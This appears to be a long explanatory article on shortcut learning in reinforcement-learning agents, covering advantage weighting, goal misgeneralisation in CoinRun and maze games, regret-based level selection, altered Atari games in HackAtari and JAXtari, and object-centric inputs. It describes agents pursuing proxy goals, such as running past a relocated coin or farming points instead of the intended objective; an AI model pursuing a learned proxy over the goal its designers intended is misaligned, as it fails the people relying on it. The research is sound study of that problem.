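An algorithm could also use Q on its own instead of the advantage. On average, both give the same update, and researchers use the advantage mainly because it makes individual updates less noisy. Suau points out that real training uses limited batches of samples, which may miss rare cases, and that the two measures then behave differently.

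Suppose the network that estimates V has dropped some information and sees only Φ(s), while Q comes from the rewards that actually followed. Let p be the probability, given what Φ shows, that the agent is in exactly state s and takes exactly action a. Then V is an average over all cases that look alike,

V(Φ(s)) = p · Q(s, a) + (1 − p) · Q̃,

where Q̃ is the average value of the other cases. Subtracting this from Q(s, a) gives Suau's theorem:

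A(s, a) = (1 − p) · ( Q(s, a) − Q̃ ).

The more often a case occurs, the smaller the factor 1 − p, and the less weight the case carries in training.

Suau works this out for the cell beside the door in Key2Door, assuming a representation that contains only the agent's location. In this version of the game the agent can see whether it has the key, so the question is whether it learns to ignore that. Moving right has a value of 1 with the key and 0 without it, whatever the agent's policy. The advantages change as the policy improves:

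| Probability of choosing the best move | Share of visits with the key | Advantage of moving right with the key | Advantage of moving right without the key |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 83.2% | 0.305 | −0.695 |
| 0.7 | 98.2% | 0.040 | −0.960 |
| 0.9 | 99.9% | 0.006 | −0.994 |

Training an agent on Q-values reinforces "move right here" at full strength on nearly every visit, and failing without the key does nothing to discourage the action. With advantages, routine successes almost stop reinforcing the action as the policy improves, while the rare failure strongly discourages it. The agent still learns nothing from a failure that never occurs in a batch, however large its weight would have been. Late in training, the main benefit is probably that thousands of easy successes no longer overwrite what the agent learned earlier about the key.

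In zero-shot tests on the same three grid worlds, again with ten seeds, PPO agents trained on advantages did well, while those trained on Q-values did poorly. REINFORCE, an older and simpler policy-gradient method, gave similar results. Swapping the key variable changed the action probabilities of advantage-trained agents more than it changed those of the other agents.

The PPO agents in *Bad Habits* failed even though they too used advantages. Suau attributes this to the fact that most implementations of PPO normalise the advantages, rescaling them within each batch to a standard range, which undoes the weighting. Consistent with this explanation, agents trained with normalised advantages failed the test in Key2Door. Larger batches improved the agents trained on Q-values in Key2Door and Diversion, but had little effect in the T-Maze.

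Reweighting may not be the whole explanation. In the T-Maze, agents trained on Q-values settled on one fixed route for each signal, while those trained on advantages kept using several. An agent that varies its route still needs the signal, so part of the benefit may come from more varied experience. Suau draws no conclusion about more complex games and says that the advantage function does not guarantee a causal representation.

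### The coin at the end of the level

A game can also supply variety through procedural generation, in which a program builds new levels from random numbers so that an agent cannot memorise them. *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2018) introduced the game CoinRun for this purpose. The character starts at the far left of a level and has to get past obstacles that kill on contact to reach a coin at the far right, which is the only source of reward. Given enough levels and training time, agents played nearly optimally on all CoinRun levels, including ones they had not seen.

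In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained PPO agents on levels where the coin that earned the reward was always at the right-hand end. They then placed the coin at random, without retraining the agents. The agents generally ran past it to the end of the level. They still avoided enemies and obstacles, so the change had not simply confused them. The researchers call this goal misgeneralisation: an agent keeps its skills in a new situation but uses them to pursue something other than what earned the reward.

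An agent that runs to the right will hit many coins by accident, which makes raw success rates misleading. In a follow-up experiment, *CoinRun* (2023), an agent trained on 100,000 levels collected the moved coin in 59.13% of test levels, while a program that chose randomly among three ways of moving right collected it in 55.50%. The small difference may come from the trained agent's skill at staying alive. Langosco and colleagues made a similar correction by calculating how often an agent would pass through an invisible coin. Their agents missed the real coin a little less often than they would have missed an invisible one, so they may not have ignored it entirely.

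PPO trains both a policy and an estimate of future reward, and in CoinRun the two had learned different shortcuts. The estimate was high at the end of a level, whether or not a coin was visible. When Langosco and colleagues made the end wall permeable, the estimate was highest just before the wall, but the agent kept moving right and went through the wall all 114 times it got there.

Placing the coin randomly in just 2% of training levels made agents pursue it far more reliably in the test, and higher percentages helped further. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) replicated the original failure and found that agents trained with coins spread over only the rightmost 20% of the level also coped with coins anywhere else.

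The same approach was less effective in a maze game where the goal was a piece of cheese. Agents that always found the cheese in the top right corner during training went there even when it was somewhere else. Langosco and colleagues then placed the cheese at random within a region around the corner. Test performance improved as the region grew, but the agents kept using location as a cue until the region was quite large.

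### How rare can the informative levels be?

A few unusual levels in training might not be enough to correct an agent that follows the wrong cue. Call a level informative if such an agent does badly in it. Let α be the share of informative levels in training, and suppose returns lie between 0 and 1. An agent that follows the wrong cue perfectly then loses at most α on average. If training stops within ε of the best possible average and α ≤ ε, it may produce this agent. Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025) proved a theorem to this effect in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*. The theorem shows that the failure is possible, but not that it will occur.

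They then measured where it does occur, using PPO agents in three procedurally generated grid worlds. They tested the trained agents, without further training, on mostly informative levels. In one world, a mouse looks for cheese that usually lies in the top left corner. In another, the cheese usually lies on a dish. In the third, the mouse earns rewards by opening chests with keys, and keys are usually scarce, so collecting every key is a good habit. With levels drawn at random, agents needed about 10% informative levels in the corner and key worlds but only about 1% in the dish world, so the 2% that helped so much in CoinRun is not a general rule.

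A better method is to choose training levels by regret, which is the best return achievable in a level minus the return the agent gets. An agent that always runs to the corner has high regret in levels where the cheese is somewhere else. A trainer that stores and replays high-regret levels will therefore show the agent more of these, even if nobody knows in advance what the wrong cue is. In the corner world, all the regret-based methods produced agents that found the cheese when only 1% of the generated levels were informative. The strongest method also made edited copies of stored levels and calculated the best possible return exactly. It was robust in all three worlds at every nonzero share of informative levels tested, down to one in 100,000.

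But exact calculation requires a solver written for the particular game. Without one, the trainer has to estimate the best possible return in a level from the agent's best result there so far. In the key world, agents rarely do well in an informative level by chance, so this estimate is too low and the level looks unimportant. The editing method with estimated regret did worse in that world than training on random levels. When the generator produced no informative levels, the regret-based methods failed too, unless the edits could create some. The approach also assumes that the reward is correct in these unusual levels.

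### The cue nobody thinks to vary

Researchers can apply the same idea to Atari by training agents on altered games. In HackAtari, Delfosse and colleagues trained PPO agents from the start on several game variations. In a version of Ms. Pac-Man with a different maze, agents trained in that maze averaged 2,228 points, while agents trained in the original maze scored 456 without any training in the new one. However, this comparison tested the first group only in the maze they had trained in, so they may have learned a fixed path through it, just as the second group seems to have learned one through the original maze.

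Agents can also learn nothing from a variation. In Donkey Kong without barrels and Kangaroo without enemies, PPO agents scored zero even when trained on those versions, because they never came across a reward to learn from. In Freeway, where a chicken has to cross a busy road, simplification helped. An agent that had failed to learn the normal game within 10 million steps succeeded when the cars stood still for the first 7 million. This gain was in learning the unchanged game, however, so it isn't evidence about shortcuts.

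Adding more randomness is not always an option either. An agent walking near a cliff edge will rightly choose a different path if many of its steps are random, so heavy noise changes the task it learns. Random actions may also be dangerous on a real machine.

The most serious limit of wider experience is that somebody has to decide what varies. CoinRun's generator changed the layout, obstacles and difficulty, but it put the coin at the end of every level, even across 100,000 levels. Sometimes the designer also has to decide what the agent should have learned. Langosco and colleagues trained agents to reach a yellow line in a maze, then offered them a choice between a red line and a yellow gem. The agents chose the gem 89% of the time. Training had not indicated whether colour or shape mattered, and only levels that separated the two and rewarded the right one could have done so.

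The same problem arises in Pong. The opponent always follows the ball, so neither random actions nor a large store of old experiences will separate the ball's position from the opponent's as cues. A generator that varied the colours, the ball's speed and the starting positions would not help either, unless its programmer also thought to make the opponent stand still.

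## What happens when the game is changed slightly

In 2024, Delfosse and colleagues released HackAtari, a collection of altered Atari games. It began with 50 variations of 16 games, including LazyEnemy, in which the opponent stands still, and a year later it had more than 224 variations of over 33 games. Agents trained on the ordinary games usually score much lower when tested on these variations without further training, often on variations where people do as well as before or better.

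### Editing a game through its memory

HackAtari changes Atari games by editing the console's memory, where a running game keeps the positions, speeds and colours of its objects, because the games' source code is not public. In Freeway, for example, memory cells 77 to 86 hold the colours of the cars, and writing 0 into all of them turns the cars black. Cells 33 to 43 control how the cars move, and writing the same number into all of them makes the cars drive side by side in a column. Another variation stops the cars completely, which makes crossing the road trivial.

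Pong stores the height of the opponent's paddle in two memory cells, 21 and 50. Overwriting cell 21 changes what the opponent does, but overwriting cell 50 has no effect, because the game doesn't use the new value and replaces it one step later. Since both cells contain the height, someone would have to write to them, not just read them, to learn which one the game uses.

HackAtari produces LazyEnemy by checking the ball's direction at every step. While the ball is moving towards the agent, HackAtari keeps writing the opponent's previous height back into memory, which holds the opponent's paddle in place. Written as an intervention, this is do(opponent's height = its previous height). It does not change the rules for the ball, the agent's paddle or the scoring.

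Other variations are much smaller. One version of Space Invaders moves the player's protective shields one pixel to the right, and another moves them three pixels. People often fail to notice either change.

This method can only change what a game keeps in its memory. In Kangaroo, where a mother kangaroo climbs ladders to reach her joey, HackAtari can remove the monkeys that attack her, but it can't move the ladders. Delfosse, Emunds and colleagues (2026) therefore rewrote more than 45 Atari games from scratch for *JAXtari*, so that a few lines of code can change almost anything in them. They checked the copies against the original manuals and played both versions side by side, but they don't claim the two are identical in every detail.

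### Why an easier game is the better test

In 2018, before HackAtari existed, Jesse Farebrother, Marlos Machado and Michael Bowling showed that DQN agents could not cope with more complex versions of the Atari games they had trained on unless they were retrained. *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence* argues that a drop in performance on a harder game doesn't reveal whether an agent had learned the wrong thing, since people also struggle when a game gets harder. If the cars in Freeway drove twice as fast, even a player who watched the right things would be hit more often.

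Simplifications avoid this problem if researchers have measured how people do on them. But a change that makes the game easier for people may not make it easier for a network. The empty-looking road, for example, may be no easier for a network that was never trained on stationary cars.

### How far the scores fell

*Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence*, a preprint presented at two workshops in 2025, reports the largest test so far. It covers six algorithms that learn from pixels. Four belong to the DQN family: DQN itself; C51, which predicts the whole distribution of possible returns rather than just the average; M-DQN, which modifies the reward to stabilize training; and i-DQN, which learns a chain of value functions at once. The other two are PPO and IMPALA, which spreads its training over many machines.

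All the agents trained on the ordinary games for 200 million frames, with sticky actions switched on. The researchers then ran them for 30 episodes on each ordinary game and each variation, without retraining, and used three separately trained copies of every agent. The test covered 17 games, or 12 for C51, with one to four variations of each. (The main text gives the number of variations as 30 in one place and 32 in another. The list in the appendix has 32.)

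The researchers converted the scores into human-normalised scores, using expert players as the human reference, and averaged them with the interquartile mean, which leaves out the top and bottom quarters of the results. A single freak game therefore has little influence. The poster for *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence* gives the following changes from the original games to the variations:

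| Algorithm | Change in average human-normalised score |
|---|---|
| DQN | −1.3 |
| M-DQN | −1.4 |
| C51 | −1.4 |
| i-DQN | −1.0 |
| PPO | −1.2 |
| IMPALA | −0.5 |

Agents that received descriptions of objects in place of pixels generally lost less.

IMPALA lost more than half its score on 10 of the 15 games that the researchers also gave to people, but its average on the variations stayed above the level of a human expert because its starting scores were so high. For example, an agent that scores four times as high as an expert can lose 60% of its score and still have 1.6 times the expert's score.

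The researchers conclude from IMPALA and the object-based agents that an agent's architecture matters more than its learning algorithm for adapting to variations. The evidence for this is weak among the pixel-based agents. IMPALA has a more complex network than the other five, which all use the original DQN's design, but its algorithm and training setup also differ. To tell which of these helped, someone would have to train DQN or PPO with IMPALA's network and repeat the test.

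For single games, the researchers use a measure called performance change. If S is the agent's score on the original game and S′ its score on the variation, and R and R′ are the scores of random play on the two versions, then

PC = [ (S′ − R′) − (S − R) ] / |S − R|.

A value of 0 means that the agent kept its whole advantage over random play, and −1 means that it lost all of it. PPO's results on Pong show how it works. Delfosse and colleagues measured S = 16.0, S′ = −12.6 and R′ = −20.1. With the score of −20.4 that Mnih and colleagues reported for random play in ordinary Pong, the advantage shrinks from 36.4 points to 7.5, so

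PC = (7.5 − 36.4) / 36.4 ≈ −0.79.

The agents lost about four fifths of what they had learned to do, but not everything.

In a follow-up experiment in JAXtari, Delfosse and colleagues trained PPO agents on 15 of the rewritten games and tested them on variations of each without further training. Scores fell on most variations, including those that simplified the game or only changed how objects looked, and seldom rose. This extends the finding to variations that memory editing could not produce, but it isn't an independent confirmation because the same research group ran both studies. The agents also trained without sticky actions, so some may have memorised routines that fail as soon as the timing changes.

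### People on the same variations

*Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence* tested whether the variations were really no harder, using players recruited through Prolific, a website that supplies paid participants for studies. The players were between 18 and 73 years old, with an average age of 33. The study avoided professional gamers, who may be good at any new game.

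The study covered 15 games, and each person played only one. They practiced the original for 10 to 15 minutes, played it for a score for another 15 minutes, and then played one variation for 15 minutes. The main text reports 128 participants, although the figure 134 also appears. According to the appendix, 160 people finished and the researchers kept data from 128, which leaves eight or nine people per game.

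In 13 of the 15 games, people scored about as well on the variation as on the original, or better. The exceptions were Ms. Pac-Man, where the variation replaces the maze, and Bank Heist. Those two variations don't count as simplifications, so an agent might fail on them just because the game is harder. In the other 13 games, people with half an hour's experience coped with changes that agents could not handle after the equivalent of 38 days of play.

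However, the study can't show how often agents fail where people succeed, because the researchers chose variations on which most of the agents had already done worse. A random sample of the 224 variations might give a smaller gap.

### What a lower score proves

The 2025 preprint concludes that agents "consistently" rely on shortcuts, but its experiments measured scores, which can fall for reasons unrelated to spurious correlations. The 2024 experiments with HackAtari help distinguish between these causes, because Delfosse and colleagues also trained PPO agents on the variations themselves. The table gives average scores for those agents, for agents trained on the original game, and for a small group of people (at least three per game) who practised only on the original.

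| Game and change | PPO trained on original: original | PPO trained on original: variation (zero-shot) | PPO trained on variation: variation | People: original | People: variation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boxing, one arm disabled | 90.9 | 1.9 | 82.2 | 0.6 | −12.8 |
| Donkey Kong, no barrels | 3,480 | 0 | 0 | 7,320 | 50,000 |
| Freeway, cars side by side | 31.4 | 20.4 | 29.1 | 21.7 | 22.4 |
| Freeway, cars all one colour | 31.4 | 24.6 | 32.7 | 21.7 | 29.3 |
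| Frostbite, ice floes stand still | 313 | 265 | 991 | 4,916 | 29,360 |
| Kangaroo, no enemies | 1,838 | 0 | 0 | 2,344 | 12,200 |
| Ms. Pac-Man, different maze | 2,312 | 456 | 2,228 | 4,592 | 6,149 |
| Pong, LazyEnemy | 16.0 | −12.6 | 18.1 | −13.7 | −12.2 |
| Space Invaders, no shields | 724 | 496 | 1,181 | 640 | 726 |

In seven of the nine rows, agents trained on the variation did far better than agents that met it for the first time. Agents can learn those variations with the same algorithm and amount of training, so the variations' difficulty doesn't explain the zero-shot scores. This check can disagree with the one based on people. In Boxing, human players did worse with one arm, but PPO learned the one-armed version with little trouble.

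Kangaroo and Donkey Kong are poor evidence of shortcuts, even though they seem to be the most dramatic failures, with agents' scores falling to zero while people's rose sharply. In ordinary Kangaroo, punching monkeys earns about 4.5 times as many points as rescuing the joey, which is the goal in the game's manual. The agents learned to punch monkeys, and the variation removed the monkeys. The agents weren't following a misleading cue, because punching really did earn points. Even agents trained without monkeys never learned to reach the joey, whereas people knew from the start that they should climb.

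A variation can change the best way to play. In one version of River Raid, where the player flies a jet up a river, the agent can shoot only when it can't avoid an obstacle, and has to earn its points by dodging. An agent that keeps trying to shoot will lose points there even if it reads the screen perfectly. JAXtari acknowledges that some modifications change the objective, the difficulty or the optimal policy, which makes comparisons ambiguous. Delfosse and colleagues recommend reporting such changes separately from visual changes and simplifications.

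Failure on Freeway with stopped cars is harder to classify as shortcut learning. *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence* lists this variant among the simple tasks that agents fail. One plausible reason is that an agent has learned to wait whenever a car is close, and now waits for a car that will never pass. Such an agent attends to the right object and follows a rule that was correct throughout training. Its score can't show whether it has learned a shortcut, because that depends on how it came to expect the car to move. If it associates each lane with a fixed speed, it ignores evidence in the four stacked frames that the car is stopped. If it does take the car's speed from those frames but has never needed to act on a speed of zero, it lacks experience rather than having a false belief about what causes what.

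#### Unfamiliar pictures

Neural networks can also fail simply because an image differs from those they trained on. Delfosse and colleagues report in JAXtari that small differences in implementation and random numbers are enough to stop a trained policy from transferring directly between two simulators of the same game. So a drop in performance after a game is changed doesn't necessarily mean that the change removed a particular cue the agent relied on.

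The result with recoloured cars in Freeway is ambiguous in this way. In the ordinary game the cars differ in both colour and speed, so an agent could learn to identify fast cars by their colour. If it did, painting all the cars alike would remove that cue, and the drop from 31.4 to 24.6 would be due to a shortcut. But the new colours might just as easily have made it harder for the network to recognise cars at all. Retraining can't distinguish between these explanations, because it fixes both problems.

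LazyEnemy adds no new colours or shapes, but it still puts the agent in unfamiliar situations. A ball near the top of the screen and an opponent's paddle near the bottom are each familiar, yet during training the agent almost never saw them together while the ball was approaching. Any test that separates two cues that always occurred together must show the agent a new combination. Researchers can, however, compare LazyEnemy with changes that are just as unfamiliar but leave the suspected cue intact. For instance, they could recolour the opponent's paddle but let it keep following the ball. If agents cope with the new colour but fail on LazyEnemy, general fragility is an unlikely explanation for the failure.

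The table has no results for agents that trained on a variation and then played the original game, which would be another useful control. An agent trained on LazyEnemy would be facing an opponent that follows the ball all the time for the first time. If such agents play ordinary Pong well, then a change in the opponent's movement hurts an agent only if it has learned to depend on that movement.

The most direct test would be to measure the direction of the agents' misses. An agent that relies on the opponent's paddle should move its paddle towards the height where the opponent stopped. The agent in the earlier worked example did this when it aimed at 104, close to the opponent at 120 and far from the ball at 40. If an agent were merely disoriented, the direction of its misses would be unrelated to the opponent's position. OCAtari already records the positions of both paddles and the ball,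 so researchers could use ordinary test games to estimate how much weight an agent gives to the opponent's paddle and to the ball.

Even without that measurement, the case for a shortcut in Pong is strong because it doesn't depend on LazyEnemy alone. LazyEnemy keeps the picture familiar but changes the rallies, which could also disrupt an agent that relies on a particular shot. Making the opponent invisible changes only the picture, so the rallies can continue as usual, yet the agents failed there too. The decision tree from the SCoBot experiments, in which the ball hardly featured, is also evidence of a shortcut. For most other games in HackAtari, the only evidence is a lower score.

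#### People who learn during the test

The comparison with people is also flawed, because an agent's network stays frozen during a zero-shot test, while a person who plays a variation for 15 minutes keeps learning. In the 2025 study, people also played the variation after the original, so they had more practice when they played it.

The 2024 results suggest that this matters. People's average score in Freeway rose from 21.7 to 29.3 when only the colour of the cars changed. The new colour is unlikely to have made the road that much easier to cross, so the rise more likely reflects practice, or chance, given how few people took part. If practice can raise a score by a third, it can also hide a drop caused by the variation itself.

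To correct for this, researchers could have half the participants play the variation first, or add a group that plays the original game twice. They could also count only each person's first attempt at the variation, which comes closest to a zero-shot test. Alternatively, they could give the agents 15 minutes of further training. At 60 frames a second that is 54,000 frames, or about 1/3,700 of the 200 million they trained on, and PPO would probably gain little from it. People would then still do better, but this would show that they learn quickly, not that they had relied on the right cues all along.

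People and agents also start from very different levels. The agents that collapsed on LazyEnemy scored −12.6. People scored about the same, −12.2, but their result counts as a success, and they had scored slightly lower in ordinary Pong, at −13.7. Beginners have plenty of room to improve and little to lose, whereas an agent near the maximum score can only get worse. A fairer comparison would use people who are already good at the original game, because they too may have developed habits that a small change would disrupt.

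### Why importance maps missed the shortcut in Pong

People can search for shortcuts without altering the game by examining the agent's network, often with an importance map, which marks the parts of the screen that most affect the network's decision. Delfosse and colleagues warn that these maps can mislead people about what the agent has understood. For Pong agents, the maps highlight the ball and both paddles, so people may believe that the agent watches the ball to reach it and watches the opponent to hit the ball past it, as a good player would.

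The map shows that the opponent's paddle affects the agent's decision, but not what the agent uses it for. The agent in the earlier example aims at 0.2·B + 0.8·P, where B is the reading from the ball and P is the reading from the opponent's paddle. A simple map measures how much the output changes when each input changes slightly, which gives 0.2 for the ball and 0.8 for the paddle, so it highlights both. It would also highlight both for an agent that finds the ball's height from the ball alone and uses the opponent's position to decide where to send its return.

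A map made from ordinary play also describes the network's response only to screens where the ball and the opponent's paddle are at nearly the same height. It can't show what the agent will do when they are far apart, which is when the shortcut shows.

Importance maps are more informative when they highlight something a player has no good reason to use, such as the timer and the clouds in the Sonic experiments by Song and colleagues. In Pong, a good player might also watch the misleading object, so the map gives no reason to suspect a problem.

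Researchers can still combine maps of an agent's attention with tests on altered games. *Attention Trajectories as a Diagnostic Axis for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) tracks how attention develops during training in agents trained with four algorithms, including DQN and PPO. In Breakout, it also tests ten agents per algorithm on altered versions of the game after every million training steps. Researchers can then check whether a pattern of attention correlates with robustness, instead of judging the pattern by whether it looks sensible. To find out what an agent uses an object for, however, they still have to change that object.

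### Agents that know more than one game

Each agent in these experiments learned a single game from scratch, so it had no way to learn that cars can stop or that an opponent can be lazy. The results for PPO and DQN may not apply to general-purpose vision-language models, which have much wider knowledge and read the rules before they start playing.

Such models have improved quickly on games that are new to them. ARC-AGI-3 is a benchmark of unfamiliar interactive games, all of which people can solve. The best score at its release in March 2026 was 0.50%. In September 2026 the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the benchmark, measured 62.7% for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on its standard test setup. These scores don't measure whether a model that already plays a game well keeps playing well after a small change.

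Specialist agents have held the lead over general-purpose models on Atari. *AtariBench* (Fu, Huo and colleagues, 2026) tested general-purpose models, including Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4, on 20 unaltered Atari games in 30-second runs. The models received written instructions, and the game paused while they chose their actions. Ready-made PPO agents were available for 16 of the games and ranked first in 14 of them. The study did not include GPT-6 Astra.

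The models struggled to tell which way objects were moving. When they were given the full record of the game so far, they often repeated earlier sequences of actions regardless of what the new frames showed. Fu and colleagues also found that models, especially weaker ones, made decisions that followed outdated text and contradicted the current picture. Despite their broad knowledge, the models evidently relied on the wrong part of their input, as did the cloned policies that copied the previous action from a number in the corner of the screen. Unlike those policies, however, these models were not trained to imitate a player of the game.

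There appears to be no published test of general-purpose models on HackAtari. Delfosse and colleagues suggest using JAXtari to test whether these models' common-sense knowledge helps when a game changes. The models would first have to play the original games well. If a model loses nearly every point in ordinary Pong, its score can't fall much on LazyEnemy, so a steady score would not show which cues it uses.

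## Whether describing the scene as objects removes shortcuts

Another way to prevent shortcuts is to keep misleading cues out of the agent's input. Instead of the raw screen, the agent receives the objects on it, such as the two paddles and the ball in Pong. It still learns through PPO and does not predict the next frame. These agents cope well when a game's colours change, but most still fail when its rules change. In Pong, agents given a plain list of coordinates did even worse than agents given pixels.

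### From the screen to a set of objects

Most of the Atari results depend on OCAtari, the tool that lists the objects in a game. To build the version that reads the console's memory, Delfosse and colleagues had people, random agents and DQN agents play while a colour filter tracked the objects on the screen. They then looked for bytes whose values changed with an object's position, and overwrote bytes to see which objects moved. The memory reader is about 50 times faster than the colour filter and keeps track of objects that blink or overlap.

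Neural networks that learn to find objects were much less accurate than the memory reader. Delfosse and colleagues compared them by F1 score, which is high only if a detector finds most of the real objects and reports few false ones. Across seven games, the learned detectors SPACE and SPOC averaged 31.5 and 77.3 out of 100, while the memory reader averaged 93.9. Experiments with OCAtari therefore test agents that get almost perfect information about objects.

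OCAtari defines objects as small things that the player can interact with. The walls in Pong and the maze in Ms. Pac-Man are background, so an agent that receives only the objects doesn't see them.

*Deep Reinforcement Learning via Object-Centric Attention* compares six ways of presenting a game to an agent. The four kinds of mask and plane in the table are versions of the paper's method, OCCAM (Object-Centric Attention via Masking).

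| Input | What the agent receives |
|---|---|
| Pixels | The screen in shades of grey |
| Object masks | The same screen, but black everywhere outside the boxes around the objects |
| Binary masks | A white box for each object on a black background |
| Class masks | A box for each object, in a shade that stands for its category |
| Planes | A separate black-and-white image for each category of object |
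| Coordinate list | Numbers for each object's position, size and other properties |

The first five inputs are images. At each step, the agent gets the last four frames and processes them with a convolutional network, which scans images with small filters. The coordinate list, which the paper calls a semantic vector, covers only the last two frames and contains no images.

### Six inputs, one game of Pong

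The researchers trained three PPO agents for each input on ordinary Pong, for 40 million frames each. They tested every agent zero-shot on two variations, for ten games each. Sticky actions were on during training and off in the main test, but they also tested LazyEnemy with sticky actions on. The table gives interquartile means, with 95% confidence intervals in brackets.

| Input | Ordinary Pong | LazyEnemy | LazyEnemy with sticky actions | Invisible opponent |
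|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pixels | 21.0 | −4.4 (−11 to 0) | −7.1 (−10 to −4) | – |
| Object masks | 21.0 | 20.0 (20 to 20) | 12.1 (10 to 15) | 21.0 |
| Binary masks | 21.0 | 11.3 (−2 to 20) | 11.6 (5 to 16) | 21.0 |
| Class masks | 21.0 | 8.3 (3 to 14) | 2.6 (−4 to 9) | 21.0 |
| Planes | 21.0 | 12.4 (−1 to 20) | 16.9 (16 to 18) | 21.0 |
| Coordinate list | 21.0 | −21.0 (−21 to −21) | −19.3 (−21 to −16) | −20.9 |

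All six kinds of agent play ordinary Pong perfectly. On the LazyEnemy variant, the agents given masks or planes all score higher on average than the pixel-based agents, while those given the coordinate list lose every point.

The ranking of the masks is much less certain. The intervals for binary masks and planes run from about zero to 20, which suggests that the three agents trained on each input differed a lot. Without sticky actions, an agent may play almost the same game ten times, so 30 games from three agents may provide little more evidence than three games. The interval of 20 to 20 for object masks therefore doesn't guarantee that a fourth agent would score 20. With sticky actions, planes come first and object masks drop to 12.1.

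Scores on LazyEnemy also vary with the test conditions, even for the same agents. In the same study, pixel-based C51 agents scored 18.0 without sticky actions and 1.3 with them. *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence* tested C51 agents from the same public collection and measured −13. So even a pixel-based agent can sometimes nearly keep its score on LazyEnemy.

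### Why a mask might favour the ball

The OCCAM paper attributes the masks' advantage to locality. A convolutional network first combines nearby pixels, and the agent can hit the ball only when it is close to the agent's paddle, while the opponent's paddle stays on the far side. The paper argues that removing the background makes it easier for the network to place the paddle by the ball.

The layout of the network that most Atari agents use makes this plausible. The network has three convolutional layers, and each unit in the third responds to a patch of 36 by 36 pixels on a screen shrunk to 84 by 84. The two paddles are about 65 pixels apart, so no convolutional unit can respond to both, but one can respond to both the ball and the agent's own paddle during roughly the second half of the ball's approach. Only the later layers, which combine information from the whole screen, can relate the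 two paddles.

A coordinate list gives the opponent's height and the ball's height as separate numbers, with no such layout to mark the ball as the nearer object. The network can use either number equally easily.

Locality can't be the whole explanation, though, because the pixel-based agents also use a convolutional network. Pong's background is mostly a flat colour and two walls, so a mask removes very little. Perhaps the masks helped by making the ball stand out more, which would raise its availability in Hermann and colleagues' sense. A binary mask built from the console's memory would also show the ball on frames where it flickers off the screen.

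The comparison with the coordinate list has a similar problem, because the list differs from the masks in the number of frames and the type of network as well as in locality. A cleaner test would rearrange the pixels of every mask in the same random order. The agent would still receive all the information, but pixels that were next to each other in the original mask would generally be separated. If agents trained on these scrambled masks failed on LazyEnemy, the loss of locality would be the likely reason.

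### New colours are easier than new rules

The same study tested its agents on variations of other games, again without retraining. Each cell in the table gives the score in the original game, then the score in the variation.

| Variation | Pixels | Object masks | Binary masks | Planes | Coordinate list |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boxing, fighters in new colours | 96 → −2 | 97 → 77 | 99 → 96 | 99 → 99 | 100 → 100 |
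| Breakout, paddle and ball redder | 290 → 52 | 324 → 171 | 360 → 349 | 380 → 374 | 49 → 47 |
| River Raid, new colours | 7,849 → 393 | 7,939 → 7,674 | 8,077 → 8,179 | 7,954 → 7,995 | 3,934 → 3,583 |
| Freeway, black cars | 32 → 23 | 33 → 22 | 33 → 33 | 33 → 33 | 30 → 30 |
| Freeway, stopped cars | 32 → 7 | 33 → 0 | 33 → 0 | 33 → 8 | 30 → 0 |
| River Raid, straight river | 7,849 → 6,689 | 7,939 → 2,904 | 8,077 → 2,705 | 7,954 → 2,932 | 3,934 → 3,063 |
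| Ms. Pac-Man, second maze | 3,174 → 168 | 5,880 → 435 | 4,833 → 426 | 7,188 → 264 | 1,697 → 73 |

The good results with new colours are partly built in. A binary mask is the same whether a car is red or black, so the agent plays the altered game with the same input as before. It hasn't learned to ignore colour, because it never receives any. Object masks do preserve the objects' appearance, and agents that use them lost points in Boxing, Breakout and Freeway. (In Freeway, they may simply have been unable to see black cars on a black background.)

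Inputs that depend on categories can also fail when an object's category changes but its behavior doesn't. In Amidar, a maze game, one variation replaces the enemy warriors with pigs that behave identically. Agents with binary masks scored 520 before the change and 531 after it, but agents with planes fell from 526 to 108. This is probably because the pigs form a new category, so the enemies no longer appear in the plane where the agents had learned to look for them.

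In the last three rows, most agents that take objects as input fail as badly as those that take pixels. A list or picture of the cars shows an agent where they are, but not how to act when they stop.

Describing a scene as objects can even make agents more reliant on shortcuts, as it did in River Raid. The masks remove the river because it is background, yet agents with masks still scored about 8,000 in the original game. The researchers explain that an agent can learn the river's course by playing. Hitting the banks causes crashes, but these agents couldn't see them and had to rely on a shortcut, their memory of where the banks were. When the river changed, they lost more than 60% of their score, compared with 15% for agents that saw pixels.

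*Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence* found a similar pattern across its 17 games. The average human-normalised score fell by 1.2 for PPO agents with pixels, 0.7 with binary masks, 0.6 with either planes or a coordinate list, and 0.2 for SCoBots, which choose their actions with a decision tree. The comparison is slightly uneven because the mask and plane agents trained for 40 million frames and the pixel agents for 200 million. The study's Pong results for masks and planes also match the OCCAM results with sticky actions, so they aren't an independent replication.

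The 20% loss that the preprint reports for the SCoBots is a share of the gap between random play and expert human play, not of their own score. The SCoBots also scored lower before the change, so their scores had less room to fall. In Breakout, for example, they started at 21 points, against 391 for the pixel-based agents, and in Kangaroo they scored zero both before and after the change.

SCoBots still did well relative to their own scores, losing less than 30% in nine of the 15 games that people also played. In Freeway with stopped cars, their score rose from 30 to 41, while the score of agents with a coordinate list fell from 31 to 0. Both kinds of agent start from lists of objects, so the list alone can't explain the difference. It might come from the SCoBots' decision tree or from the choice of concepts the tree uses.

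### Deleting a concept by hand

A SCoBot's readable decision tree can use named relations, including distances, an object's speed, and the point where an object will cross another's path. In one frame of Skiing, the agent steers right because the left flag is more than 15 pixels away horizontally.

The names also let a person choose what to remove before training. Delfosse and colleagues list whole objects, properties such as colour, relations or the pairs of objects they apply to, and actions with no use in the game. The Pong agents trained without the opponent in their input learned to win with steep shots that the opponent struggles to reach.

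In causal terms, the deletion removes an arrow from the graph of the agent's decisions. An agent with the full list can have both

ball → agent's move

opponent's paddle → agent's move,

but after the deletion only the first is possible. Freezing the opponent's paddle can no longer mislead the agent, whatever it learned in training. Wider experience gives no such guarantee, because the agent may still learn to use the opponent.

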